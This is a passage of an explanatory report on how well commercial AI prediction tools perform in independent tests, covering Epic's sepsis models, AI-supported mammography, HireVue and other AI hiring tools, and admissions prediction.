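In 2021, a team at the University of Michigan published its own test of Epic's sepsis model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. The researchers applied the model to 38,455 stays at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The AUC was 0.63. At a cut-off of 6 points, within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays. Sepsis occurred in 843 of these, about one in eight. The model missed the other 1,709 cases, so its sensitivity was 33%.

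### Why the two figures differed

Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis and its onset differently. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a summary from the university's health policy institute, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that Epic counted patients whom hospitals had billed for sepsis, although billing practices vary between hospitals and departments. Epic also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health agencies use, and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted.

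The timing matters because the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at 2 pm. The order pushes the patient's score past the cut-off at 2.15 pm, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 5 pm. If testers count every score up to 5 pm, they credit the model with a warning nearly three hours ahead, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis. If they count only the scores from before the order, the model gets no credit. An antibiotic order partly stands in for the outcome, like the blood pressure drugs in the study that Kapoor and Narayanan criticised.

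Singh didn't think Epic's analysis was wrong, given its definition of sepsis. Epic's figure measured how well the model identified patients whom clinicians would treat and bill for sepsis, but a hospital buying a warning system needs to know how well it detects sepsis that clinicians haven't yet noticed.

The model's performance also varies by hospital. Patel and colleagues combined three studies of the original model covering 11 sites and found a pooled AUC of 0.65. Individual sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so none reached the bottom of Epic's range. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

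### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the Michigan findings in a statement reported at the time by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company argued that the researchers had chosen a low cut-off suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that doctors and nurses on the ward would use a higher one to reduce false alarms. It also pointed out that hospitals tune the model before they use it.

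The choice of cut-off doesn't explain the AUC of 0.63, because AUC covers every possible cut-off. A cut-off above 6 points would have reduced false alarms, but the model would then have missed at least the 67% of sepsis patients it missed at 6 points, and probably more.

Epic's other argument is stronger. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, and Epic said these patients might otherwise have been missed. To find them, staff would have had to check 6,971 flagged patients, or about 38 for each one found. If a check takes ten minutes, that is more than six hours per extra patient. A hospital might accept this for a condition as deadly as sepsis if the warning comes early enough to help and staff don't start ignoring it because of the other alerts.

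The 183 patients were 7% of everyone with sepsis, but Jercich's article describes the model as identifying only 7% of the sepsis patients whom clinicians missed. That is a much worse result than the researchers reported, so news stories can exaggerate a model's failures as well as its successes.

Epic also said that customers had "complete transparency" into the model. The researchers' complaint that the model was opaque could still be true, because customers could see documents that outsiders could not.

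### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses boosted decision trees instead of logistic regression, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 across three sites. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) cites a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees as the source for these figures.

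Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, each of which had retrained it. The team included Singh and Andrew Wong, who had both worked on the 2021 study. For each health system, the team found the cut-off at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUC | AUC counting only scores before clinicians acted | Cut-off score for 60% sensitivity | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
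|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

This time Epic's figure held up. The new model also beat the old one at all four systems, where the old one's AUCs in the same patients were 0.65 to 0.84. The new model was typically 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of clinicians' first sign of suspicion.

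The last column makes the result less impressive. The model is unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice and excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. At Michigan, this removed 30% of sepsis cases. The model caught 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of all cases. Some of the excluded patients were probably already very ill when they arrived, and no model could have given staff much warning.

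The model's alerts were also live during the study. An alert may have prompted a doctor to order antibiotics and cultures. Those orders were part of the study's definition of sepsis, so the alerts could have added to the cases used to score the model. Wong and colleagues found no rise in the rate of sepsis after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small.

In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the new version on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston without retraining it. It ran silently, so alerts could not influence doctors. The AUC was again high, at 0.86. Better training data and a better definition of sepsis therefore probably explain more of the improvement than local retraining does, though the change of algorithm may also have helped.

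But the 0.86 depends on how Tuttle and colleagues counted. They first took each patient's highest score, using only the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who developed it and the whole stay for everyone else. This ignores false alarms that septic patients set off earlier. Patients without sepsis also had less time to set off a false alarm, because their median stay was under five hours, compared with nearly seven days for those with sepsis. When the researchers instead tested the scores hour by hour against whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the average AUC was 0.62, and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24.

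Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions and found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours. The two teams used different methods, and the Boston hospitals had not retrained the model, so the 0.62 may be too low. Both results are well below the per-patient figures. Hospitals should look at the per-patient result if they use the score to draw up a daily list of patients to watch, and at the per-prediction result if they use it to interrupt nurses with alerts.

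Neither study examined whether patients did better. Wong and colleagues didn't test simpler sepsis checklists on the same patients, so their evidence that the new model beats such checklists comes from comparisons with other studies. The most direct practical finding may be that more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version in August 2025, compared with 95 using the new one.

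### Epic's other tools

Patel and colleagues collected 22 external validations of Epic's tools, and the gap between Epic's figures and the independent ones varied widely. The original sepsis model was one of the worst cases.

| What the tool predicts | Epic's AUC | Pooled AUC in independent tests | Range across sites | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 | 7 |
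| Sepsis (original version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 | 3 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 | 5 |
| Death within months or a year | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 | 2 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1 |

The deterioration and intensive care figures were accurate on average, and the readmission figure was only slightly too high. Some of the other gaps are partly due to which patients the studies included. Two of the three studies of the end-of-life tool included only cancer patients, who are more alike in their risk of dying and so harder to rank. In the third, which covered 215,731 older adults, the tool had an AUC of 0.82, closer to Epic's 0.89.

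These results make it hard to apply one discount to all of a company's claims. A hospital that subtracted 0.10 from every Epic figure would have underrated the deterioration index and overrated the sepsis model.

### How many products have published evidence

Few medical AI products have had as much independent testing as Epic's. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021) examined 100 AI products that companies could legally sell in Europe for reading medical images. They found no peer-reviewed evidence of efficacy for 64 of them. The other 36 had 237 papers between them, about half of which had no funding or co-authors from the seller. Most papers measured the software's accuracy on its own. Only 18 products had evidence that they affected doctors' judgments, treatment, patients' health or costs.

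Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, repeated the survey for March 2023, when the market had grown to 173 products. The share of products with at least one paper had risen from 36% to 66%, and the share with evidence of wider effects from 18% to 31%. Among the 85 products in both surveys, the share with a paper rose from 39% to 81%, so many companies produce evidence after they start selling. The share of papers that were independent didn't improve, going from 49% to 45%.

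These counts show whether a paper exists, but a product with several papers may still perform poorly, and one without any may have good evidence in the confidential files that European regulators require. Van Leeuwen and colleagues point out that software that only measures the size of a brain region may not need a trial of its effect on patients' health.

The most recent count, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026), covers devices authorised in the United States by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The researchers linked only 34 of the 1,357 AI devices authorised by December 2025 to registered trials, three of which mainly measured outcomes such as death or serious illness. They found trials through registration numbers in FDA documents, so they probably missed some that independent researchers ran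 later. The number of devices tested on such outcomes is likely to be higher than three, but still a tiny share of the total.

### Recalls

Products with no reported clinical validation may also be more likely to go wrong. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 FDA-cleared AI devices to recall records and found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices (6.3%). The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (range 1.6 to 4.7). Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 recalls, and 43% of all recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for comparable devices in general.

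Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar pattern at first. In a largely overlapping set of 903 devices, companies had recalled 7.8% of those without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. But they had also recalled 12.1% of devices that combine software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of those that are software alone. After adjusting for such differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device would have a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty around both figures was far larger than the gap between them.

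The link between missing evidence and recalls is plausible, but much of it may be due to the type of product. Recalls are also a poor measure of whether a claim that a model predicts better is true. A company may recall an accurate scanner because of an electrical fault, and it may never recall a model that ranks patients badly but works as designed.

### AI and mammograms

The claim that AI can improve breast cancer screening has held up much better, although it has changed. In January 2020, *Nature* published a Google study in which an AI system read mammograms (breast X-rays) more accurately than radiologists had. Its false-positive rate was 5.7 percentage points lower in US data and 1.2 points lower in UK data. Its rate of missed cancers was 9.4 points lower in the US data and 2.7 points lower in the UK data. The system also outperformed all six radiologists in a separate test.

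Google didn't release the code, saying it depended too heavily on the company's internal tools. In October 2020, Benjamin Haibe-Kains and other scientists objected in the same journal that nobody could properly check the work without the code and a fuller account of the methods. Google's researchers supplied more detail but still withheld the code. The critics were right that outsiders couldn't reproduce the result, but this didn't show whether it was wrong.

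The best evidence since then concerns a different product and a more modest claim. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard method or to reading with version 1.7 of Transpara, a commercial AI system. Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Transpara also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, who still made the decisions.

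The researchers published their results in stages. Among the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052), and the researchers concluded only that detection had not declined. In the full trial, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without it, an increase of 29%, and their reading workload fell by 44%.

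Finding more cancers isn't necessarily better for patients, because some would never have caused harm. The final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), therefore looked at interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next screening. These are often cancers that radiologists missed or that grew quickly.

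| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, or about 82 women compared with 93, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results are compatible with anything from roughly 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers concluded that AI-supported reading was non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than a margin they had set in advance. Gommers and colleagues acknowledged that the trial was too small to show that AI was better on this measure, as Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported.

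ecancer, a cancer news site, nevertheless wrote that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. This leaves out the uncertainty and replaces interval cancers with all breast cancer diagnoses, even though radiologists using AI diagnosed more cancers in total.

The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but sensitivity can rise just because radiologists find more cancers at screening, even if interval cancers don't fall. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. With AI it is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4%. Radiologists found about 75 more cancers with AI, but only about 11 fewer women had an interval cancer, so most of the extra cancers would not have shown up before the next screening.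 Some would have been found then, at a later stage, and others might never have caused harm.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, argues that the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. It also cites two non-randomized studies in which AI raised detection by 17% and 18%. The trial can't yet show whether fewer women die. Its most secure result is that one radiologist with AI can replace two for most mammograms without losing accuracy, which matters a great deal in countries short of radiologists.

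Even this result applies to only one version of one product. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares version 1.7 with the newer 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. For interval cancers, the shares were almost the same (44.5% and 45.0%). The newer version is probably at least as good, but the trial didn't test it.

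### Why one claim failed and the other held up

The original sepsis model and AI-supported mammography differ most in how researchers defined success. Epic's original definition of sepsis depended on what clinicians did and hospitals billed, so the model could score well by following doctors' decisions. In MASAI, a cancer that everyone missed could appear months later as an interval cancer and count against the method that missed it. The revised sepsis model's figures held up after Epic changed the definition of sepsis and fixed other problems, which supports the view that the definition mattered.

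MASAI also randomly assigned women to two complete ways of working, one with AI and one without, so the two groups should have been similar. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 without such a comparison, so hospitals couldn't tell whether the alerts would add anything to their doctors' judgment. The Michigan team tried to answer that question with its count of 183 patients, but hundreds of hospitals had already installed the model by then.

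Differences between the tasks probably matter too. A mammogram is a fairly standard image that radiologists read once, while the sepsis model makes a new forecast every 15 minutes from records that vary with each hospital's routines. A sepsis model may therefore be less accurate than a mammogram reader even if its developers do everything right.

Both products are proprietary, so secrecy alone doesn't explain why one worked and the other didn't. Researchers established this by running both on their own patients, without rebuilding either from its code. The code would still have helped them find out why the sepsis model failed. A hospital could have discovered the failure itself by running the model for a few months with the alerts off.

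## Hiring tools

An employer that buys software to score job applicants may wait months to see how its new employees perform, and it never learns how the people it rejected would have done. A hospital can compare a sepsis score with what happened to the patient within days. Employers also rarely share performance records, so outside researchers usually can't test hiring tools the way the Michigan team tested Epic's sepsis model.

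Vendors may see those records, but they mostly publish summaries. Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, used vendors' disclosures to examine how they build and validate hiring algorithms. The study focused on bias, so it doesn't show how well any of the tools predicts job performance. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of AI in recruitment, accept company documents as evidence of how a product is designed but not of whether it works.

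### What "accuracy" means in hiring

A hiring tool can be "accurate" without predicting job performance, because its scores may instead match human raters' marks, the employer's past choices or the qualifications in a job description. Castleman, Shen and colleagues point out in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* that earlier research on résumé screening measured accuracy by agreement with human ratings or by overlap with people employers had already hired. If a company's recruiters undervalue applicants without degrees, a model that copies them perfectly will appear 100% accurate and repeat their mistake.

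Castleman and colleagues designed a test that doesn't depend on recruiters. For each of 186 job descriptions, they used AI to write a résumé with every required qualification. They then made a weaker version by removing some of those qualifications and a stronger one by adding others that the employer preferred. A model should always choose the stronger of two résumés. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 96% of the time, but many of the models scored below 95%, and scores were lower when the résumés were more alike. Larger and newer models did better, so those released since may make fewer mistakes.

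They call this percentage "criterion validity", although in hiring research that term normally means correlation with job performance. The test can expose a model that misses an obviously better résumé, but it can't show that the preferred applicant would do the job better, because the qualifications in a job description may not predict performance, and few real applicants have everything a rival has and more.

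### HireVue's two sets of figures

The American company HireVue sells automated video interviews, in which applicants record answers to set questions and software scores them. Its white paper, *HireVue's Assessment Science* (Leutner, Liff and colleagues, 2021), reports correlations of 0.25 to 0.49 between interview scores and "job-related outcomes". It also suggests that machine learning may improve on structured interviews, because human raters have biases and forget details.

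A later peer-reviewed study, *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* (Liff, Mondragon and colleagues), reported lower figures. The average correlation with performance was 0.24 across five organisations and 1,124 people. Four of the five researchers worked for HireVue, so they had no obvious reason to understate the correlation.

To build the scoring models, Liff and colleagues trained 30 people to mark real applicants' recorded answers on a five-point scale for qualities such as adaptability and problem solving. At least two people marked each answer. Software then transcribed the answers and converted the words into thousands of numerical features, and a regression model was trained to predict the average mark from them. The model used only the applicants' words, not their voices or faces. The researchers also penalised it for giving different average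 scores to different demographic groups, which slightly reduced its agreement with the human markers.

On held-out answers, the model's scores correlated 0.66 with the raters' marks on average. This measures only agreement, so it doesn't show whether the raters or the model can predict job performance. In earlier research, human-scored structured interviews had an average uncorrected correlation of 0.32 with job performance. If the model predicts performance only by imitating raters who are about that accurate, its correlation with performance should be about 0.66 × 0.32 = 0.21. The observed correlation was 0.24, so the software is probably a cheap and slightly less accurate substitute for a trained rater.

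| Document | Job | What the score had to predict | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White paper | Flight attendants | Hiring outcomes | 53,194 | 0.49 |
| | Technology sales representatives | Sales | 380 | 0.42 |
| | Tutors | Clients' ratings | 6,345 | 0.35 |
| | Drivers | Safety behaviour | 710 | 0.34 |
| | Shop sales staff | Staying for a year | 696 | 0.29 |
| | Hotel reservation sales staff | Sales | 404 | 0.25 |
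| Peer-reviewed study | Insurance sales staff | Revenue relative to marketing costs | 228 | 0.27 |
| | Insurance customer service staff | Customer satisfaction | 259 | 0.26 |
| | Sports retailer's call centre staff | Supervisors' and customers' assessments | 165 | 0.23 |
| | Insurance customer service staff | Supervisors' ratings | 180 | 0.23 |
| | Maintenance workers | Supervisors' ratings | 292 | 0.20 |

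The white paper's highest correlation, 0.49, is for predicting whom an airline hired as flight attendants, not how well they did the job. If recruiters saw the scores, the software may have influenced the decisions it was supposed to predict. Without that figure, the simple average of the white paper's correlations falls from 0.36 to 0.33.

The remaining gap between 0.33 and 0.24 may come from how HireVue built the models. The white paper describes custom assessments, which the company trains to predict one customer's chosen outcome, and seems to present the table's figures as examples. In the peer-reviewed study, models trained on human marks scored people at five other organisations without retraining, which is external validation. A general model may well predict less accurately than one built for a single employer.

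The white paper doesn't give the number of customers studied, so its examples may be among HireVue's better results. It lists only "initial" sample sizes, so the correlations may come from fewer people than listed. It also doesn't make clear whether HireVue tested each custom model on people outside that model's training data.

The white paper also contains an arithmetic error that an outside reviewer might have caught. In an example about reducing bias, it divides a 53% pass rate for women by an 80% pass rate for men and gets 0.76. The correct ratio is 0.66; a 70% pass rate for men would give 0.76. The mistake doesn't affect the correlations, but it suggests that nobody checked the document closely.

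The peer-reviewed study has limits too. Liff and colleagues didn't register their analysis in advance, and the full list of interview questions is proprietary. They had no human ratings of the interviews in the five organisations, so they couldn't compare the software with human raters on the same applicants.

### Corrected and uncorrected figures

Liff and colleagues compared their software's correlation with job performance, 0.24, with the 0.32 for structured interviews in the 2022 review by Sackett and colleagues, which drew on 105 results. The comparison is fair in one respect, because neither figure is corrected. Allowing only for chance, the software's true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.18 to 0.29, so it probably predicts a little less well than a typical structured interview. But the jobs and measures of performance differed, so this is weaker evidence than a direct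 comparison.

People more often quote the corrected figures. Sackett and colleagues estimate these at 0.42 for structured interviews, 0.40 for tests of job knowledge, 0.33 for work samples (in which applicants do part of the job) and 0.31 for tests of general mental ability. An older and still widely cited review by Schmidt and Hunter (1998) gave 0.51 for both structured interviews and mental ability tests.

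The corrections adjust for errors in measuring performance and, in some studies, for range restriction. Two managers often disagree about the same employee, and this error lowers the correlation between any score and their ratings. To correct for it, researchers divide the correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability, which is roughly the correlation between two managers' ratings of the same people.

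If that reliability is 0.60, its square root is 0.775. HireVue's 0.24 becomes 0.31, and the uncorrected 0.32 for structured interviews becomes 0.41, almost the same as Sackett and colleagues' published 0.42. (Three of HireVue's five organisations used measures other than supervisors' ratings alone, which may be more or less reliable, so the 0.31 is only an illustration.)

| AI figure | Structured interview figure | Apparent gap |
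|---|---|---|
| 0.24, uncorrected | 0.32, uncorrected | 0.08 |
| 0.31, corrected | 0.41, corrected | 0.10 |
| 0.24, uncorrected | 0.41, corrected | 0.17 |
| 0.31, corrected | 0.32, uncorrected | 0.01 |

Only the first two rows compare like with like. A critic could cite the third to claim that the software is about half as good as an interviewer, and a vendor could cite the fourth to claim that it is just as good. HireVue's white paper describes its uncorrected correlations as "comparable" to those for structured interviews, but cites Schmidt and Hunter, whose figures include corrections. A like-for-like comparison would have been more favorable to HireVue, since four of its six correlations are above the uncorrected interview figure of 0.32.

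Range restriction could also change the gap. In four of the five organisations, HireVue interviewed applicants before the employer hired them, and the employer may have used the software's scores to decide whom to hire. Liff and colleagues didn't know enough about each employer's process to correct for this, so 0.24 may be too low an estimate for all applicants.

### When a weaker predictor is still useful

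Liff and colleagues describe their software's predictive validity as slightly lower than that of human-rated interviews, and argue for the software mainly on cost. An employer that spends 30 minutes rating each of 25,000 interviews a year would save 12,500 hours by using it. The researchers see it as an alternative to early screening methods such as a recruiter's phone call.

A cheaper method can lead to better hires if it lets an employer assess more applicants. Suppose a company has 500 applicants for 50 jobs and can afford structured interviews for only 100 of them, picked at random. If it hires the best 50 of those 100, they should perform on average about 0.26 standard deviations above the average applicant (0.80 × 0.32). If software with a correlation of 0.24 scores all 500 and the company hires the top 50, the average is about 0.42 (1.75 × 0.24).

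The advantage disappears if the company can interview everyone, and it shrinks if the company already has a reasonable way to pick the 100. Using the software to choose whom to interview would probably work better than either method alone. The software improves hiring in this example even though the claim that it predicts better than an interviewer is false.

### Personality scores from video interviews

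Some vendors also score personality from video interviews, and some let employers use questions the model never trained on. Hickman, Bosch and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, tested whether such scores carry over to new people and questions. The US National Science Foundation funded the work, so it is a useful check on vendors' own research.

Researchers recorded mock interviews with 1,073 online workers and students in three samples, each with different questions. They trained one set of models to predict interviewees' answers to a personality questionnaire and another to predict ratings from people who had watched the videos. They then tested each model on the two samples it wasn't trained on.

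| What the models learned to predict | Average correlation within the same sample | Average correlation in the other samples |
|---|---|---|
| Observers' ratings | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| People's own questionnaire answers | 0.12 | Below 0.10 |

Models trained on observers' ratings stayed accurate in new samples on average, but results differed widely between traits. Extraversion scores correlated 0.64 with observers' ratings in new samples. All three extraversion models gave higher scores to people who said more, spoke louder and faster, and smiled more. Agreeableness scores did less well in new samples, where correlations for two of the three models fell from above 0.40 to 0.28.

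When 99 students did two interviews, the correlation between their first and second emotional stability scores averaged only 0.23. Scores from two models trained on different samples were almost unrelated across the two interviews. An applicant could therefore get a very different result depending on which version of the software an employer bought.

Leutner and Aichholzer (2020), of HireVue, had earlier warned in *Digital Video and Game Based Assessments* that age, attractiveness or gender might influence the observers' ratings used to train models, and called for more research that used questionnaires. Hickman and colleagues' results suggest that questionnaires are a poor alternative to observers' ratings for training video-interview models, but the worry about bias remains, because a model trained on those ratings can copy the observers' prejudices.

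The study didn't test job performance, but the scores were somewhat related to school and university results. For example, one model's conscientiousness scores had a correlation of 0.21 with students' school grades. SIOP, the American professional body for industrial and organisational psychologists, described the evidence as mixed and advised employers to proceed cautiously.

### AI that conducts the interview

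The best evidence for AI in hiring comes from a trial in which AI asked the questions and humans judged the answers. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with a recruitment company filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Recruiters then decided whom to hire based on the interview and a standardised test.

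The main comparison covers 53,660 of the 67,056 eligible applications, out of 70,884 in total. Applicants in the AI group were 12% more likely to receive an offer. They were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to still be there after 30 days, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). Professional recruiters had forecast that AI would do worse.

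These are relative increases among all applicants, so they don't mean each new employee was more likely to stay. Suppose 60 of every 1,000 applicants start work after human interviews, and 45 of them stay for a month. With AI interviews, about 71 would start and 53 would stay, so about 75% of new employees stay in both cases. The trial found no clear difference in productivity, and Empiricrafting's *Can an AI Interview You Better Than a Human?*, a podcast discussion of the results, reports no significant difference in dismissals.

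The company therefore hired more people of about the same quality from the same number of applicants. The AI interviews may have given recruiters better information, helping them recognise suitable people they would otherwise have rejected. If recruiters had only become more lenient, the extra employees would probably have been somewhat worse. But the extra employees were a small share of the total, so the average might barely change even if they were noticeably worse. The result is good evidence that AI interviews helped this company fill jobs, but weaker evidence that they improved its predictions.

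ERE's headline *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025) is accurate if "interviewers" means the people who ask the questions. The study doesn't show that AI judged applicants better than recruiters, because the AI didn't make the hiring decisions. In a July 2026 version of the study's paper, Jabarian and Henkel describe AI agents as a technology for collecting information.

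The trial avoids some of the usual weaknesses of vendors' research. Jabarian and Henkel work at universities, and they lodged an analysis plan with a public trial registry under the title *Voice AI and Job Interviews*, so outsiders can compare the plan with the reported results. But ERE reported that the AI interviewer was the recruitment company's own product, so the company had an interest in the outcome. Jabarian told Chicago Booth Review's *Are AI Interviews Better?* that the company is now deploying its own AI.

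The AI interviews also had drawbacks. About 7% had technical problems, and recruiters took roughly twice as long to review them as human interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. The extra time may have led to better decisions, in which case a company that hurried the reviews would gain less. A company with a fixed number of vacancies may also benefit less than one that is short of staff, unless it uses the extra suitable applicants to be more selective.

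### Adding an AI interview to a résumé

A second pair of experiments tested whether an AI interview adds information that a résumé lacks. Aka, Palikot and colleagues ran them on micro1, a recruitment platform whose AI interviews applicants for 30 to 40 minutes and writes a report on their skills (*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, 2025). Two of the four researchers were affiliated with micro1, and the scoring method is proprietary.

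In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed the AI interview. The researchers randomly assigned them to recruiters who saw only the résumé and an automated résumé score, or to recruiters who also saw the AI's report. A hiring manager then interviewed the shortlisted applicants without knowing which group they came from, and passed 46% of those shortlisted with the report and 29% of those shortlisted without it.

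In the first experiment, the difference was 17.5 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 1 to 34. The second experiment covered 34,493 applications for one junior engineering job, and applicants in one group had to do the AI interview before a recruiter considered them. Shortlisted applicants in that group passed at a rate 20 percentage points higher, with a plausible range of about −3 to 43. Both results suggest a benefit, but they are too imprecise to show how large it is.

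Aka and colleagues also used older records of 4,372 candidates to predict who would pass the final interview. On held-out candidates from the same platform, adding the AI's report raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.79 for junior candidates and from 0.78 to 0.86 for others. The larger gain for junior candidates makes sense, since they have less experience to put on a résumé. The researchers think their experimental results are close to the most that an AI interview can deliver, because the experiments covered junior technical jobs.

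The experiments compared the AI interview with a résumé and an automated keyword score, so they don't show that it beats a structured interview with a human. They also used another interviewer's decision as the outcome. A hiring manager who doesn't know which applicants had an AI report is a better check than a rater whom the model learned to imitate, but passing an interview isn't the same as doing the job well, and Aka and colleagues had no data on job performance or on how long people stayed.

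Aka and colleagues checked LinkedIn five months later to see which applicants had a new job. In the second experiment, 23% of applicants who passed the AI interview and 21% of those who failed it reported one, compared with 16% of those who never completed it. Having a new job is a poor measure of ability, and not everyone updates their profile, so this is weak evidence about the AI's judgment. They think completing the interview may mainly show how keen someone is to find work.

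About 75% of the applicants invited to the AI interview didn't complete it, and a test that covers only those who did can't detect the loss of good applicants. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) studied such losses in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, a field experiment with about 3,000 applicants for US technology jobs. According to Aka and colleagues' summary, requiring an AI-assessed interview cut the number who continued by about 53%, and the effect was largest among women and the most qualified. An employer could therefore rank the remaining applicants more accurately and still make worse hires.

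## University admissions and student success

Universities can check a prediction more easily than employers can, because they record every student's grades and know who graduates. They already have school grades and admissions test scores as predictors, so an AI score is worth paying for only if it improves on them.

### School grades and test scores

Whether admissions test scores or school grades are the better predictor depends on the university. *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges* (Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues, 2025) covers 14,620 students at several of the most selective US colleges. Scores on the SAT or ACT, the two main admissions tests, accounted for 18.6% of the variation in first-year grades, and school grades for 4.7%. Both figures include a small contribution from differences between colleges and years.

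In some less selective settings, school grades are instead the better predictor. Among students from Chicago's public schools, they predicted graduation much better than ACT scores did, and an older study of the University of California also found that school grades predicted better than test scores. Friedman and colleagues suggest that grade inflation may explain part of the difference, since many applicants to top colleges have grades near the maximum of 4.0. Range restriction also affects these comparisons, because they cover only students who enrolled. A company could therefore beat "traditional predictors" easily by comparing its model with whichever of the two, school grades or test scores, predicts worse at a given college.

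### What a new score adds

Incremental validity is the improvement in prediction from adding a new score to what the university already knows. In the Ivy-Plus data, test scores and school grades together account for 18.9% of the variation. Adding school grades to test scores contributes only 0.3 percentage points of that, while adding test scores to school grades contributes 14.2. An AI score that accounts for 10% of the variation by itself could likewise add almost 10 percentage points to what the university can already predict, or almost nothing.

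Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing the Role of Standardized Tests in University Admissions*, analysed 13,092 applications to a US master's programme in public policy and predicted grades in its first economics and statistics courses. A model with applicants' previous grades and the strength of their universities explained 18% of the variation in course grades. Adding 396 details, mostly extracted by AI from transcripts, references, CVs and essays, raised this to 24%. When the model also had scores on the GRE, a test for graduate applicants, it explained 35% with or without the extra details.

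Better predictions also improve admissions less than the percentages suggest. If the programme admitted the 20% of applicants with the highest predicted grades, adding GRE scores to the simpler model would raise the class's average grade from 3.58 to 3.63. About 87% of decisions would stay the same, and most of the others would involve similar applicants near the cut-off. If predictions and grades follow bell curves, the gain in average grade is:

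gain = σ × (r₁ − r₀) × k

Here σ is the standard deviation of grades, r₀ and r₁ are the two models' correlations with grades, and k depends on how selective the programme is (1.4 if it admits 20% of applicants, 2.1 if it admits 5%). Explaining 35% of the variation in grades instead of 18% nearly doubles the share explained, but raises the correlation only from 0.43 to 0.59, because the correlation is the square root of that share.

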